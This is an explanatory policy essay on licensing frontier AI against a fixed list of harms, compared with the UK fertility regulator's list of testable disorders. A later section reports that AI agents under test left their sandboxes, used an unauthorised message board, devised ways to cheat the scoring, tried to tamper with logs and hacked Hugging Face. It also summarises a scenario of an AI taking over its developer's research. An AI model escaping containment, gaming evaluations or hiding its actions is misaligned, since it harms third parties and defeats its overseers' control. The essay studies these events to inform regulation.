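# Licensing high-stakes AI training and deployment against a fixed list of harms

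## What an AI licence is and what the list of harms does in it

A licence is permission that someone must get from a regulator before starting an activity that the law otherwise forbids. Governments license airlines, power stations, drug manufacturers and banks. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe the usual pattern, in which the operator gets permission first, reports to the government regularly afterwards, and follows rules that make the activity safer. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have proposed similar licences for the most powerful AI models.

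In one version of the proposal, the regulator judges each application against a written list of harms, which might include help with making a biological weapon and attacks on computer networks. An applicant gets the licence if it can show that it has every listed harm under control. Before spending a fortune on a model, a developer can find out what the regulator will examine, and an official cannot reject an application on a ground not mentioned before. However, the regulator cannot consider a harm missing from the list, however bad it is. Any such scheme therefore raises the question of whether a list can make licensing predictable without leaving out the worst harms.

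### What a licence could cover

The proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that roughly match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced in existence. One such model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about virology, and its developer does not know in advance what people will do with it. Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, instead defined a frontier model as a highly capable model that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they propose come before anyone knows what the model can do. They left out narrow systems, such as a program that only searches for toxic molecules, which they thought more targeted laws should cover. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for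 a regulator to use.

A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes a model. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) explains that a new model starts as random numbers on a large cluster of specialised chips and acquires its abilities by working through huge amounts of data. This can take several months for a frontier model.

Deployment means making a model available for use. It is external when people outside the developer can use the model, whether through a website, other companies' software or by downloading its parameters. It is internal when the model is available only within the developer, such as to its engineers.

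A model's dangers also depend on how someone sets it up. A configuration is a model together with its training method, tools, permissions, degree of autonomy, users and safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers connected a language model to the internet, let it run code and gave it remote control of an automated laboratory. In some cases the model would plan and carry out workable syntheses of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Without the laboratory, the same model could only have written down the steps. A regulator that licenses a model therefore has to specify the configuration.

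### One release under different rules

Suppose a firm has finished training a new frontier model and plans to sell access to it next month.

If the law requires only notification, the firm tells the government that the model is coming and releases it on the planned day. If the law requires registration, the firm must also put its name, and perhaps some details of the model, on an official register. Officials then know whom to watch, but they still cannot hold up the release.

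In an audit, an outside examiner compares the firm's practices with a standard and reports the result. A bad report may embarrass the firm or lead to a penalty, but it does not in itself stop the release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Illinois requires frontier developers to have outside checks of this kind, while California only requires developers to disclose whether they used one. In certification, the examiner also attests that the firm or the model meets the standard, and the firm can show customers the certificate. A firm can release a model without a certificate if certification is voluntary, but if the law forbids sale without one, the certificate is in effect a licence.

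Under after-the-fact liability, a firm can release a model without an official reviewing it first. If the model then harms people, they or an enforcement agency can sue.

To get a licence, a firm has to apply, hand over its evidence and wait for permission. Releasing the model without permission breaks the law even if the model never hurts anyone. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something close to this in a 2025 bill that would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal evaluation programme. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would owe $1 million for each day it ran without clearance, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

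Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, a research organisation, traces support for licensing to the worry that some harms of advanced AI could be severe, so a rule that applies only after the damage is done would be a poor fit. A court can order a firm to compensate people whose data it leaked, but it can do much less for the victims of an epidemic.

American law has mostly used lighter tools than licensing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A federal executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release. However, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) argues that an unpublished federal framework now amounts to licensing in practice.

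### Trigger, list, test and review

Anyone who designs a licensing scheme has to decide who must apply (the trigger), which harms the regulator judges (the list), what counts as proof (the test) and how long the regulator's decision lasts (the review).

The trigger determines whether a firm needs a licence at all. In the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it was training that used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Computing power is an attractive trigger because a firm can estimate it before training starts. But it is only a rough sign of danger, since better data or algorithms can give a smaller training run the same abilities, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested it as an initial filter. A trigger could instead be a specific ability, such as creating novel biological agents, which the law firm Pillsbury mentioned in its account of a May 2023 Senate hearing.

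The trigger determines whether a firm needs a licence, not whether it will get one. If a model is large enough to need a licence but poses none of the listed harms, the regulator should approve it. If the trigger is based only on computing power, a small model that could cause a listed harm needs no licence.

The list names the harms that the regulator judges. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed that developers of the very largest models should have to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks, according to the Office of Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous abilities:

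- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals
- mounting cyberattacks that could do catastrophic harm
- evading human control through deception

The senators' list omits disinformation and loss of human control, and the researchers' examples omit nuclear risk. The researchers called their examples "just a few salient possibilities", which is reasonable in a paper but gives a licence applicant little guidance.

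How much an omission matters depends on the legal form of the list. With a closed list, the regulator may consider only the listed harms when it judges an application. An amendable list binds the regulator until a set procedure changes it. A catch-all clause extends a list to unlisted harms of a similar kind or severity.

Suppose the firm's model is alarmingly good at disinformation, but the list covers only weapons and cyberattacks. Under a closed list, the regulator has to grant the licence. Under an amendable list, it still has to grant the licence unless disinformation is added before the decision, though later applicants may face a longer list. With a catch-all clause, the regulator can refuse now if it considers the harm similar to those listed or grave enough, but the firm loses some of the certainty it wanted from a list.

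The licensing test determines what the applicant must prove. At the May 2023 hearing, Gary Marcus, a professor and critic of the AI industry, discussed a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. In Pillsbury's summary, a developer would have to make a safety case and prove that the benefits of its system outweigh the harms. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Anderljung and colleagues described a different test, in which a developer gets and keeps its licence by complying with specified safety standards, such as risk assessments and scrutiny by outside experts. Under this second test, a firm might carry out every required assessment and still release a dangerous model, if the assessments miss the danger.

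The review covers both the individual licence and the rules behind it. A regulator might reopen the firm's licence because users have found a way round the model's safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information about a released model appears. Reopening the list of harms is a larger step because it changes what every later applicant has to show. The four senators wanted officials to keep re-evaluating the required safeguards as threats and technology change.

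### Where the idea came from

On 19 April 2023, Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, told a US Senate panel that large models could help people develop cyber and biological weapons and run disinformation campaigns at scale. "I think we need a licensing regime," he said, as the news site MeriTalk reported.

On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same proposal to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and it drew far more attention. He called for a regulator to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to withdraw licences. The quotation comes from *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an Understanding AI article urging caution about the whole project. Senator Lindsey Graham was keen on the idea and wanted a system in which only certified AI programs could operate and only the regulator could issue or revoke a licence.

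Blumenthal and Hawley, the subcommittee's two leading members, announced a framework for legislation that September. The text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal covers advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models in high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. An independent body would license developers on condition that they maintained programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and companies would remain liable for harm, so the framework combined most of the tools above. Its licensing provisions contain no list of harms, but the part on liability names breaches of privacy and violations of civil rights as harms for which companies would be liable after the fact.

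In the same year, Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence resembles drug approval, where a company can sell a medicine only after proper testing. They doubted that this would be enough if models became capable of large-scale harm, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. Developers also use new models internally and test them on small groups, which blurs the line between development and deployment, and they may never release some models. A development licence could require developers to protect their models from theft and to assess the risks before each new training run.

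They found precedents for controlling development too. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate for testing and fly under restrictions. The Federal Select Agent Program works from a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and requires most people who possess anything on it to register, follow handling rules and submit to inspections.

The same authors considered licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other forms of regulation look inadequate, and they warned that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Premature rules might lock in a poor understanding of the technology, and regulation can entrench the companies that are already ahead. But they were judging models that, in their view, did not yet appear to have severely dangerous capabilities.

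In January 2024, Smith added an earlier stage, licensing the hardware. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a frontier model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. He also described a simpler arrangement with a single deployment licence, which the regulator would grant only if the developer had trained the model safely and securely.

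Congress is considering AI licensing again in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime for advanced models. It describes the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, as a plan for government evaluators to test models before internal or external deployment.

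## Licensing by listed conditions: embryo testing in the United Kingdom

Fertility clinics in the United Kingdom already work under a licence tied to a written list. Before a clinic transfers an embryo to a woman's womb, it can take a few cells and test their genes, but only for purposes that Parliament has set out. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), also decides, disorder by disorder, which disorders caused by a fault in a single gene clinics may test for. This testing is called preimplantation genetic testing for monogenic disorders (PGT-M). The HFEA's list has more than 2,000 entries, and its published minutes show in unusual detail what running such a list requires.

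### What the law allows

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* wrote the present rules on embryo testing into Schedule 2 of an older Act, passed in 1990. A clinic with the right licence may test an embryo for five purposes and no others:

- to find an abnormality that may affect the embryo's capacity to result in a live birth
- to find a gene, chromosome or mitochondrion abnormality, where there is a "particular risk" that the embryo has one
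- to learn the embryo's sex, where there is a particular risk of a serious disorder that affects only or mainly one sex
- to find out whether the child's tissue would match that of a seriously ill brother or sister
- to settle whose eggs or sperm produced the embryo, if that is in doubt

PGT-M falls under the second purpose, for which the HFEA must also be satisfied that a person with the abnormality faces a "significant risk" of a "serious physical or mental disability", a "serious illness" or "any other serious medical ...". This differs from the "particular risk" test, which a couple usually meets because one of them, or someone in the family, carries a faulty gene. The disorder meets the "significant risk" test if people who inherit the fault are likely enough to become seriously ill. Schedule 2 does not define "serious".

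The law therefore contains one list inside another. Parliament chose the five purposes, and ministers can change them by regulation, though they cannot use that power to let parents choose a child's sex for non-medical reasons. The HFEA keeps the list of disorders and can add to it without going back to Parliament, which makes that list much easier to amend.

### How a disorder gets on the list

If a couple's disorder is missing from the list, a licensed clinic must apply on their behalf to have it added. According to the HFEA's web page for patients, *Approved PGT-M and PTT conditions*, a decision usually takes two to three months, and the HFEA invites comments from anyone who knows the disorder.

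The application goes to the Statutory Approvals Committee, which meets monthly. An independent expert reviews the clinic's description of the disorder, and Genetic Alliance UK, a charity for people with genetic diseases, writes a statement on how the disorder affects patients and their families. According to the HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2025), several committee members valued these statements as a way to hear from patients. The committee then works through a flow chart. The HFEA's *SAC decision trees* (2025) require members to give reasons both for finding the risk significant and for finding the condition serious.

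On 29 October 2024, for example, the HFEA decided on an application from the Centre for Reproductive and Genetic Health, a fertility clinic, to test for disorders linked to the gene NR5A1. These disorders can disrupt the development of the sex organs and the adrenal glands. According to the minutes of the HFEA's *Statutory Approvals Committee* (2024), four members considered the application with a specialist adviser and a lawyer. They had the expert's review, the charity's statement, a research paper, 16 comments from the public and the minutes of three earlier decisions, the oldest from 2005.

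If either parent has a relevant mutation, each embryo has a 50% chance of inheriting it. The effects vary widely. Some parents who pass on the mutation have no symptoms, while other people are born with ambiguous genitalia, go through a series of painful operations and risk life-threatening adrenal failure. Treatment can ease some of these effects but cannot cure the disorders. The committee judged the disorders by their worst symptoms, found that they met the test and approved three of them together. It did not consider two other disorders linked to the same gene, because the expert had read the application as excluding them.

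The committee considers a disorder's worst symptoms, so it can approve testing for one that is mild in many of the people who have it. It chose to read "significant risk" and "serious" this way, and a stricter committee could have read them differently.

Once a disorder is on the list, other licensed clinics can test for it when a couple has the particular risk. The committee frequently considers similar disorders alongside the one in the application and may approve several at once. It decided nine PGT-M applications at two meetings, in December 2025 and January 2026, according to a committee report published with the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 21 January 2026*. It approved seven outright, approved testing for an inherited kidney cancer for the applicant patient only, and refused testing for a form of congenital anaemia.

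The list had 438 disorders in January 2016 and more than 2,000 by May 2026, according to the HFEA's board paper *Embryo testing* (2026). The HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026) papers show that applications rose from 45 to 84 in the year to March 2026. The committee's chair, Frances Flinter, had earlier attributed the growth to advances in genomics, which let doctors diagnose more complex disorders, and to more people having tests for faulty genes before treatment. A disorder may be missing because no British clinic has ever applied for it, not because the committee turned it down, according to the HFEA's *PGT-M conditions*, the public version of the list.

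### Reviewing the clinic and reviewing the list

A clinic's licence normally lasts up to four years, and the HFEA must inspect the premises at least every two years. At the end of 2025, 134 licensed centres held 142 licences, 89% of which ran for the maximum length, according to the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 11 March 2026*. The HFEA took no enforcement action that year. It can suspend a licence but rarely does, and in *Modernising fertility law* it asks for a wider range of powers, including fines. The HFEA checks how well the clinic does its work, and when it renews a licence it does not reconsider whether cystic fibrosis is serious enough to test for.

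A disorder that was serious when the committee approved it may become less so once doctors can treat it. Flinter told the board in September 2025 that the HFEA therefore reviews the whole list every five to six years, checking whether treatment now available on the National Health Service changes the committee's assessment (HFEA, *Authority meeting*, 2025). A disorder that no longer meets the legal test can come off the list.

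In July 2013 the HFEA promised to review the list every five years, but it finished the last review in 2017 and missed the next, due in 2022. The current review began in 2025, with outside experts helping to go through the entries, and Flinter expected to present the results in autumn 2026. The list had only 438 disorders the year before the last review, so most of today's entries have probably never been through one of these reviews.

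Meanwhile, the HFEA found a problem with one very broad entry. Before Parliament set the present testing rules, the regulator had approved "chromosomal rearrangements (various)" as a group, so clinics did not need approval for each one. A chromosomal rearrangement is a piece of a chromosome that is missing, duplicated or in the wrong place. Newer methods detect many more of these, including tiny deletions with little or no known effect on health, and clinics had begun asking about some that were technically approved. The HFEA concluded that the entry might be allowing unlawful tests, because nobody had checked each rearrangement for risk and seriousness. In May 2026 the board agreed to remove the entry. Most of this testing could continue under the first purpose, but some clinics would have to apply for approval they had not needed before.

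### Where the list comes under strain

PGT-A, or preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy, checks whether an embryo has the wrong number of chromosomes. It falls under the first purpose because an abnormal number can prevent a live birth. The couple therefore does not need to have a known disorder in the family, and the committee does not have to approve a condition.

Whether an embryo test is legal depends on its purpose, not on whether it benefits patients. HFEA staff told the board in 2025 that a patient's "best interest" has no bearing on which tests are legal. The HFEA rates the evidence for tests separately, and its rating of PGT-A has changed. BioNews' *PGT-P in the UK*, a critical response to the regulator, says that the HFEA's scientific advisers rated the test red in October 2019 because there was a lack of evidence of benefit and some evidence of harm. By July 2023 they had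 rated it green for reducing the chance of miscarriage for most patients. The HFEA's *Emerging technologies in embryo and gamete testing* (2026), a paper for the same advisers, still notes that PGT-A often leaves fewer embryos to transfer. PGT-A is legal whatever its rating, and most licensed clinics offer it.

Cheap genome sequencing has also made informed consent harder to obtain. Once a couple has a particular risk of one abnormality, the second purpose lets a clinic look for "any other" abnormality that also meets the test of risk and seriousness. In January 2016, when testing cost more and there were fewer disorders to look for, the HFEA agreed that clinics could test for more than one disorder on the list if the patients consented. A laboratory can now read an embryo's entire genome at once. But to give informed consent, a couple would need an explanation of every disorder and an offer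 of counselling, which the HFEA considers impossible for 2,000 disorders.

It may also be unfair to let couples with one disorder in the family check their embryos for many others when couples with no such history cannot. In May 2026 the board agreed in principle that clinics could obtain information on some other listed disorders, but members wanted to see the detailed guidance before it went out. In 2025 members had heard that testing companies often report results that clinics did not request, and that the companies could filter these out for British clinics but choose not to.

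PGT-P tests embryos for traits and diseases that many genes influence, such as height or heart disease. A company adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to produce a polygenic score, which estimates how likely the future child is to develop the disease or trait. In *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*, Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, argues that PGT-P fits none of the five purposes. He says that there is no particular risk to begin with and that the scores do not establish a significant risk of serious illness. Because the law allows embryo testing only for the listed purposes, Parliament did not have to ban PGT-P by name.

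BioNews' *Remarks from the fertility regulator* describes patients who still get the scores by obtaining their embryos' genetic data from a British clinic and sending it abroad. They then ask the clinic to transfer a particular embryo. Thompson says a clinician who acts on such a request breaks the law. He also argues that patients have no automatic right to the raw data, because data that cannot lawfully guide treatment in the UK does not count as the patient's personal data.

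The response in BioNews disputes the last point. Under data protection law, people generally have a right to see their own genetic data, and neither the courts nor the Information Commissioner, who enforces that law, has settled how far an embryo's data belongs to the patient. The response also questions whether a restriction on using data in treatment removes the right to see it. If the response is right, the HFEA could not stop patients from getting the scores. It could still discipline a clinic that acted on them, but a clinic may not know why a patient prefers one embryo to another.

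### The opposite default for AI

People have cited British fertility law as an example for AI. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a speaker praised the Warnock report of 1984, an official inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research, for settling what ought to be done as well as what could be done. Verity Harding's *AI Needs You* draws lessons for AI from the history of IVF, the space race and the internet. Both look to the broader history, and nobody seems to have published an argument for the narrower comparison between the HFEA's list of disorders and a list of AI harms. The argument below therefore rests on how the two kinds of list work.

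Clinics may test embryos only for conditions on the HFEA's list, so leaving a condition off prohibits the test. A list of AI harms instead sets out the dangers an applicant has to control, so leaving a harm off means the applicant doesn't have to control it.

One of the disorders that the HFEA's committee approved for testing in January 2026 affects brain development and is caused by faults in a gene called RNU4-2. It had no number yet in OMIM, the standard catalogue of genetic disorders. Clinics could not use PGT-M to look for it until the committee had considered and approved it, so the lawmakers of 2008 did not need to have heard of the disorder for the rules to cover it. Before the decision, however, a family at risk would have had to delay treatment or go ahead without the test.

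A hypothetical AI regulator has a closed list of four harms: the biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks in the framework from Romney and his fellow senators. A developer proves that it has all four under control in its new model. While checking the evidence, an official notices that when thousands of copies of the model trade bonds for different clients, they tend to sell at the same moment, which could crash the market. Financial collapse is not on the list, so the regulator has to grant the licence. Lawmakers can add financial collapse later, but by then banks may be using the model. If the developer has released it with open weights, which anyone can download, nobody can recall it.

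Swapping the defaults changes both results. If British law had allowed every embryo test except those on a list of dangers, PGT-P would have been legal until somebody added it. If an AI licence listed permitted uses, the regulator could refuse to add bond trading until the developer had dealt with the problem. A list of permitted uses might work for a narrow product, such as a system that only summarises hospital records. For a general-purpose model, it would forbid nearly everything customers want to do until officials had approved each use, and no developer could list every use in advance. Proposals for frontier models therefore tend to list harms instead, but they lose the HFEA's protection against anything unforeseen.

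The default also affects who asks for additions. Clinics and families want a longer HFEA list because each new entry lets them test for another disorder, so they identify many of the missing ones. An AI developer has no such reason to propose another harm, since each addition gives it more to prove. The regulator, outside researchers or victims would have to identify the missing harms. If the HFEA is slow to add a disorder, a family waits for a test, but a regulator that is slow to add an AI harm may keep licensing models that cause it.

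### How well the entries are defined

Genetic disorders are also much easier to list than AI harms. Most disorders on the HFEA's list have an OMIM number, so a clinic and the regulator can be sure they mean the same disorder. When an application is for a disorder without a number, the committee consults research bodies. For many disorders, geneticists know the odds of inheritance (50% in the NR5A1 case) and a laboratory can test an embryo for the specific fault, which stays the same if the patient changes clinics.

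Even so, people disagree about which disorders are serious. Kate Nakasato, who led a study comparing the rules in three countries, called the question "tricky" in an interview with Medical Xpress (2022). She gave the example of a Japanese patient with retinoblastoma, an inherited cancer of the eye, who wanted PGT-M. The case did not meet Japan's standard of severity, but some people argued that the disease could badly affect a child's daily life, and Japan eventually revised its definition. Others worried that this would lead to tests for other disorders that do not threaten life. The British committee has to make the same kind of judgement, but it does so for a specified disorder.

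An AI regulator would often lack that starting point. "Cyberattack" could mean defacing a website or shutting down a hospital, and no catalogue gives each version a number. The regulator would also have no equivalent of the 50% chance of inheritance, because the likelihood that a model will help with a serious attack depends on its configuration and the targets' defences. Both can change after the regulator grants the licence.

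Some AI harms are more specific than others. Helping someone make a named pathogen is closer to a disorder with an OMIM number, because experts can at least agree on the organism and the steps required. "Cyberattack" is more like "chromosomal rearrangements (various)", an entry that covered both grave and harmless abnormalities. The HFEA could remove that entry and still have about 2,000 precise ones. An AI regulator that started with four or five broad headings would first have to decide which attacks it meant to prevent, on what targets and with how much damage.

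## What needs the licence: a capability, a training run, a model or a use

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An agent is a model that can take a series of actions on its own, such as running code and acting on the result. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and each one worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from everything outside it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a universal way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper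 with logs.

About 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to METR's full report (reposted by beSpacific, 2026), which draws on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI had at first described it as an attempt to get the solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

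Any licensing scheme must set a point that a developer cannot pass without permission, and the July break-in is a useful test of where that point should be. OpenAI had not released the agents, so a law that required a licence only for release would not have applied to them. Cyberattacks are on most proposed lists of harms, including the four senators', but a list has no effect on a developer that doesn't need a licence.

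### Data centres

The earliest thing a regulator could license is the hardware. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips. Its owner also knows who rents the chips. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a plan from a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, would require a "compute licence" for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) also includes hardware monitoring, along with permits based on independent private audits.

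ControlAI's threshold is low enough that 100 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip that many companies used to train models in 2024, would reach it. Each H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, 100 of them would take more than three years to perform 10^25 operations, above which ControlAI would require a separate licence for training. A low threshold makes it harder to hide a large training run by splitting it between small sites, but it would also cover universities and companies that have no plans to train a frontier model.

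The owner of a data centre can say who rented how many chips and for how long, but usually not what the customer did with them. In July, a regulator with only this information would have known that OpenAI was using a lot of computing power, but would have known nothing about the message board.

### Training runs and the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds

A regulator can learn more by requiring a licence at the start of a training run. The developer has to book the chips and prepare the data in advance, so it can tell the regulator roughly how much computation it will use. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and by six. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

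Llama 3.1 would need a training licence under ControlAI's plan, which sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure, but only to presume that a model poses systemic risk and give its developer extra duties. Llama 3.1 falls well short of the 10^26 threshold in the FRONTIER Act, a US bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A cluster of 30,000 H100s working at 40% of top speed would pass 10^25 in about ten days but would need more than three months to reach 10^26.

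Training computation has become a weaker guide to danger because developers now have several other ways to make a model more capable. After the first long run, they train the model further, for example by rewarding it when it solves a problem. This may add important abilities with far less computation than the first run used. The July version of the FRONTIER Act therefore counts the original run together with any later "substantial modification", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

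Adding up the training runs works well if one company does them all. But if one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25, the total is over the threshold even though neither company has exceeded it alone. The July bill leaves the definition of a substantial modification to a later rule. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives the small model many of the large one's abilities at a fraction of the cost.

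Tools such as a web browser or a laboratory add abilities without adding to the count of training computation. So does more computation at the time of use, when a developer lets a model work on a problem for hours instead of seconds or runs many copies at once. A training threshold applies equally to one copy answering questions and 1,200 copies trying to hack a website, because the training was the same.

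Progress in training methods also makes a fixed threshold less effective. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now will take less than 10^25 in three and a half years. To keep covering that ability, the regulator would have to lower the threshold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so lowering it would take another act of Congress. There is also a case for raising the threshold, because large training runs become routine as chips get cheaper, and a fixed threshold then covers more and more ordinary models.

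A compute threshold therefore works best as an initial filter, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested. It is also one of the few triggers that works before training starts. Under ControlAI's plan, OpenAI would have needed a licence before training the model behind the July agents, assuming the run exceeded 10^25 FLOP. It would have had to present a plan for managing the risks, including how it would shut down a system that proved too dangerous. The regulator could have made secure sandboxes a condition of the licence. But it would have set that condition before anyone had seen the model, and it might not have thought to ask how 1,200 isolated agents could contact each other.

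### Capabilities

A licence could instead apply to a dangerous ability, however much computation went into it. This is closer to what the public cares about, because harm comes from what a system can do. ControlAI would forbid some abilities outright, even in models below its thresholds, including surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, improving or developing other AI systems, and escaping a "designated environment". It would also forbid a system from accessing outside systems, even with permission, if the regulator thought the access was unsafe. A developer that broke these rules could lose its licences and face prosecution, and the regulator could delete its systems.

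Licensing a capability is difficult because a developer cannot be sure what a model can do until the model exists. The developer can forecast the model's abilities before training and test for them during training, but if an ability that needs a licence appears between two tests, the developer has broken the law without knowing it. A test can also miss an ability that users later find with a better prompt or a new tool.

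The ban on escaping would have covered the July agents. However, the obvious way to find out whether a model can escape is to confine it and let it try. If the sandbox is weak, the test causes the harm the law forbids. A rule about abilities therefore needs a rule about how developers test for them, and the testing rule has to apply before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous.

### Finished models

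Once training ends, the developer has a file of weights that an outside examiner can test. Everyone can agree on which model they are discussing, and the regulator can test its abilities directly instead of guessing them from the size of the training run. This testing should happen before the model's first real use, while the developer can still fix it or decide not to use it.

Approval of a model covers only what the examiner tested. The developer may later change its weights through further training, or make it more capable without changing the weights by adding tools. An examiner who tested one copy in July would also have learned little about what 1,200 copies would do together, because a single agent has no other agents to communicate with on a shared message board.

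### Release to the public

Release is the easiest of these events to observe, because the company announces its new model and customers start using it on a date anyone can check. Senator Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a package described in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues explain that the Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model and would involve independent verification organisations in testing it. They say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

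AI companies have also supported government power over model releases. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 framework, would let the government stop, or at least discourage, the release of a model that might well cause a catastrophe.

Requiring a licence at release suits harms that outsiders cause. An outsider cannot get help making a pathogen from a model that only the developer's staff can use, unless someone steals the model. For a model with open weights, release is also the last point at which refusing a licence makes any difference. But the requirement depends on having enough examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test each release would constrain developers only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests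 AI models, has the capacity to do the testing.

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would not have stopped the July break-in, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues more broadly against relying on approval at release. It draws on *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which an AI system takes over its company's research in late 2027 and builds a successor that works against human interests. By December 2027 the leaders of the company and the government are deferring to the successor, so a regulator that waited for the public launch would be too late.

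The essay adds that delaying release can make things worse, because society has less chance to understand and prepare for the technology if the public has only old models while companies use much stronger ones internally.

*AI 2027* is a scenario, so it can show how a release gate might fail but not how likely that is. The July break-in is stronger evidence, but only that unreleased agents can harm outsiders. The worry about delay applies to any long wait before release, but it doesn't justify leaving internal models untested. If anything, it favours testing a model before its first internal use, so that the developer doesn't have to start the process when it wants to sell the model.

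European law has a similar gap. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that this places tests like OpenAI's outside the Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act might still apply, because the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions and Hugging Face is a real company. But OpenAI had meant to keep the test inside its sandboxes, and the Act's rules on real-world testing seem to be written for planned trials. If the lawyers are right, a developer's duties could depend on whether it had put the model on the market, even though the damage to Hugging Face would be the same.

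### Use inside the developer

After the summer's incidents, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for mandatory, independent tests. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), calls for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

The government currently sees little of what happens inside AI companies. No federal agency had advance visibility into the July break-in, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides. His Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can do AI research. Federal evaluators could also ask developers how much of this work their systems complete without human review. The bill would not require anyone to get permission, but a regulator would need this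 kind of information to license internal use.

Internal use also has no clear start date. Engineers try out a model while it is still in training, and at some point one of them asks it to fix a real bug. A law that requires a test "before internal deployment" has to specify whether that counts as deployment. A workable threshold might be the first time the model can act on the company's real computers or code, since a developer has to grant that access and can record it.

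Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators working inside AI companies would test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed too dangerous. The sponsors published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs' complaint that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Her co-sponsor Don Beyer says they are still seeking comments on the text.

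Whether the bill's testing requirement would have applied in July depends on what counts as deployment. OpenAI was evaluating the agents, and the bill would require an evaluation before deployment. If tests are exempt, agents could break out of a test before the requirement applied to them, possibly with a government evaluator present.

Other parts of the draft fit the incident better. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face. CAISI could also require a company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". If that power extends to evaluations, CAISI could require someone to watch the agents' communications during a test and stop the test if the agents start using an unauthorised channel.

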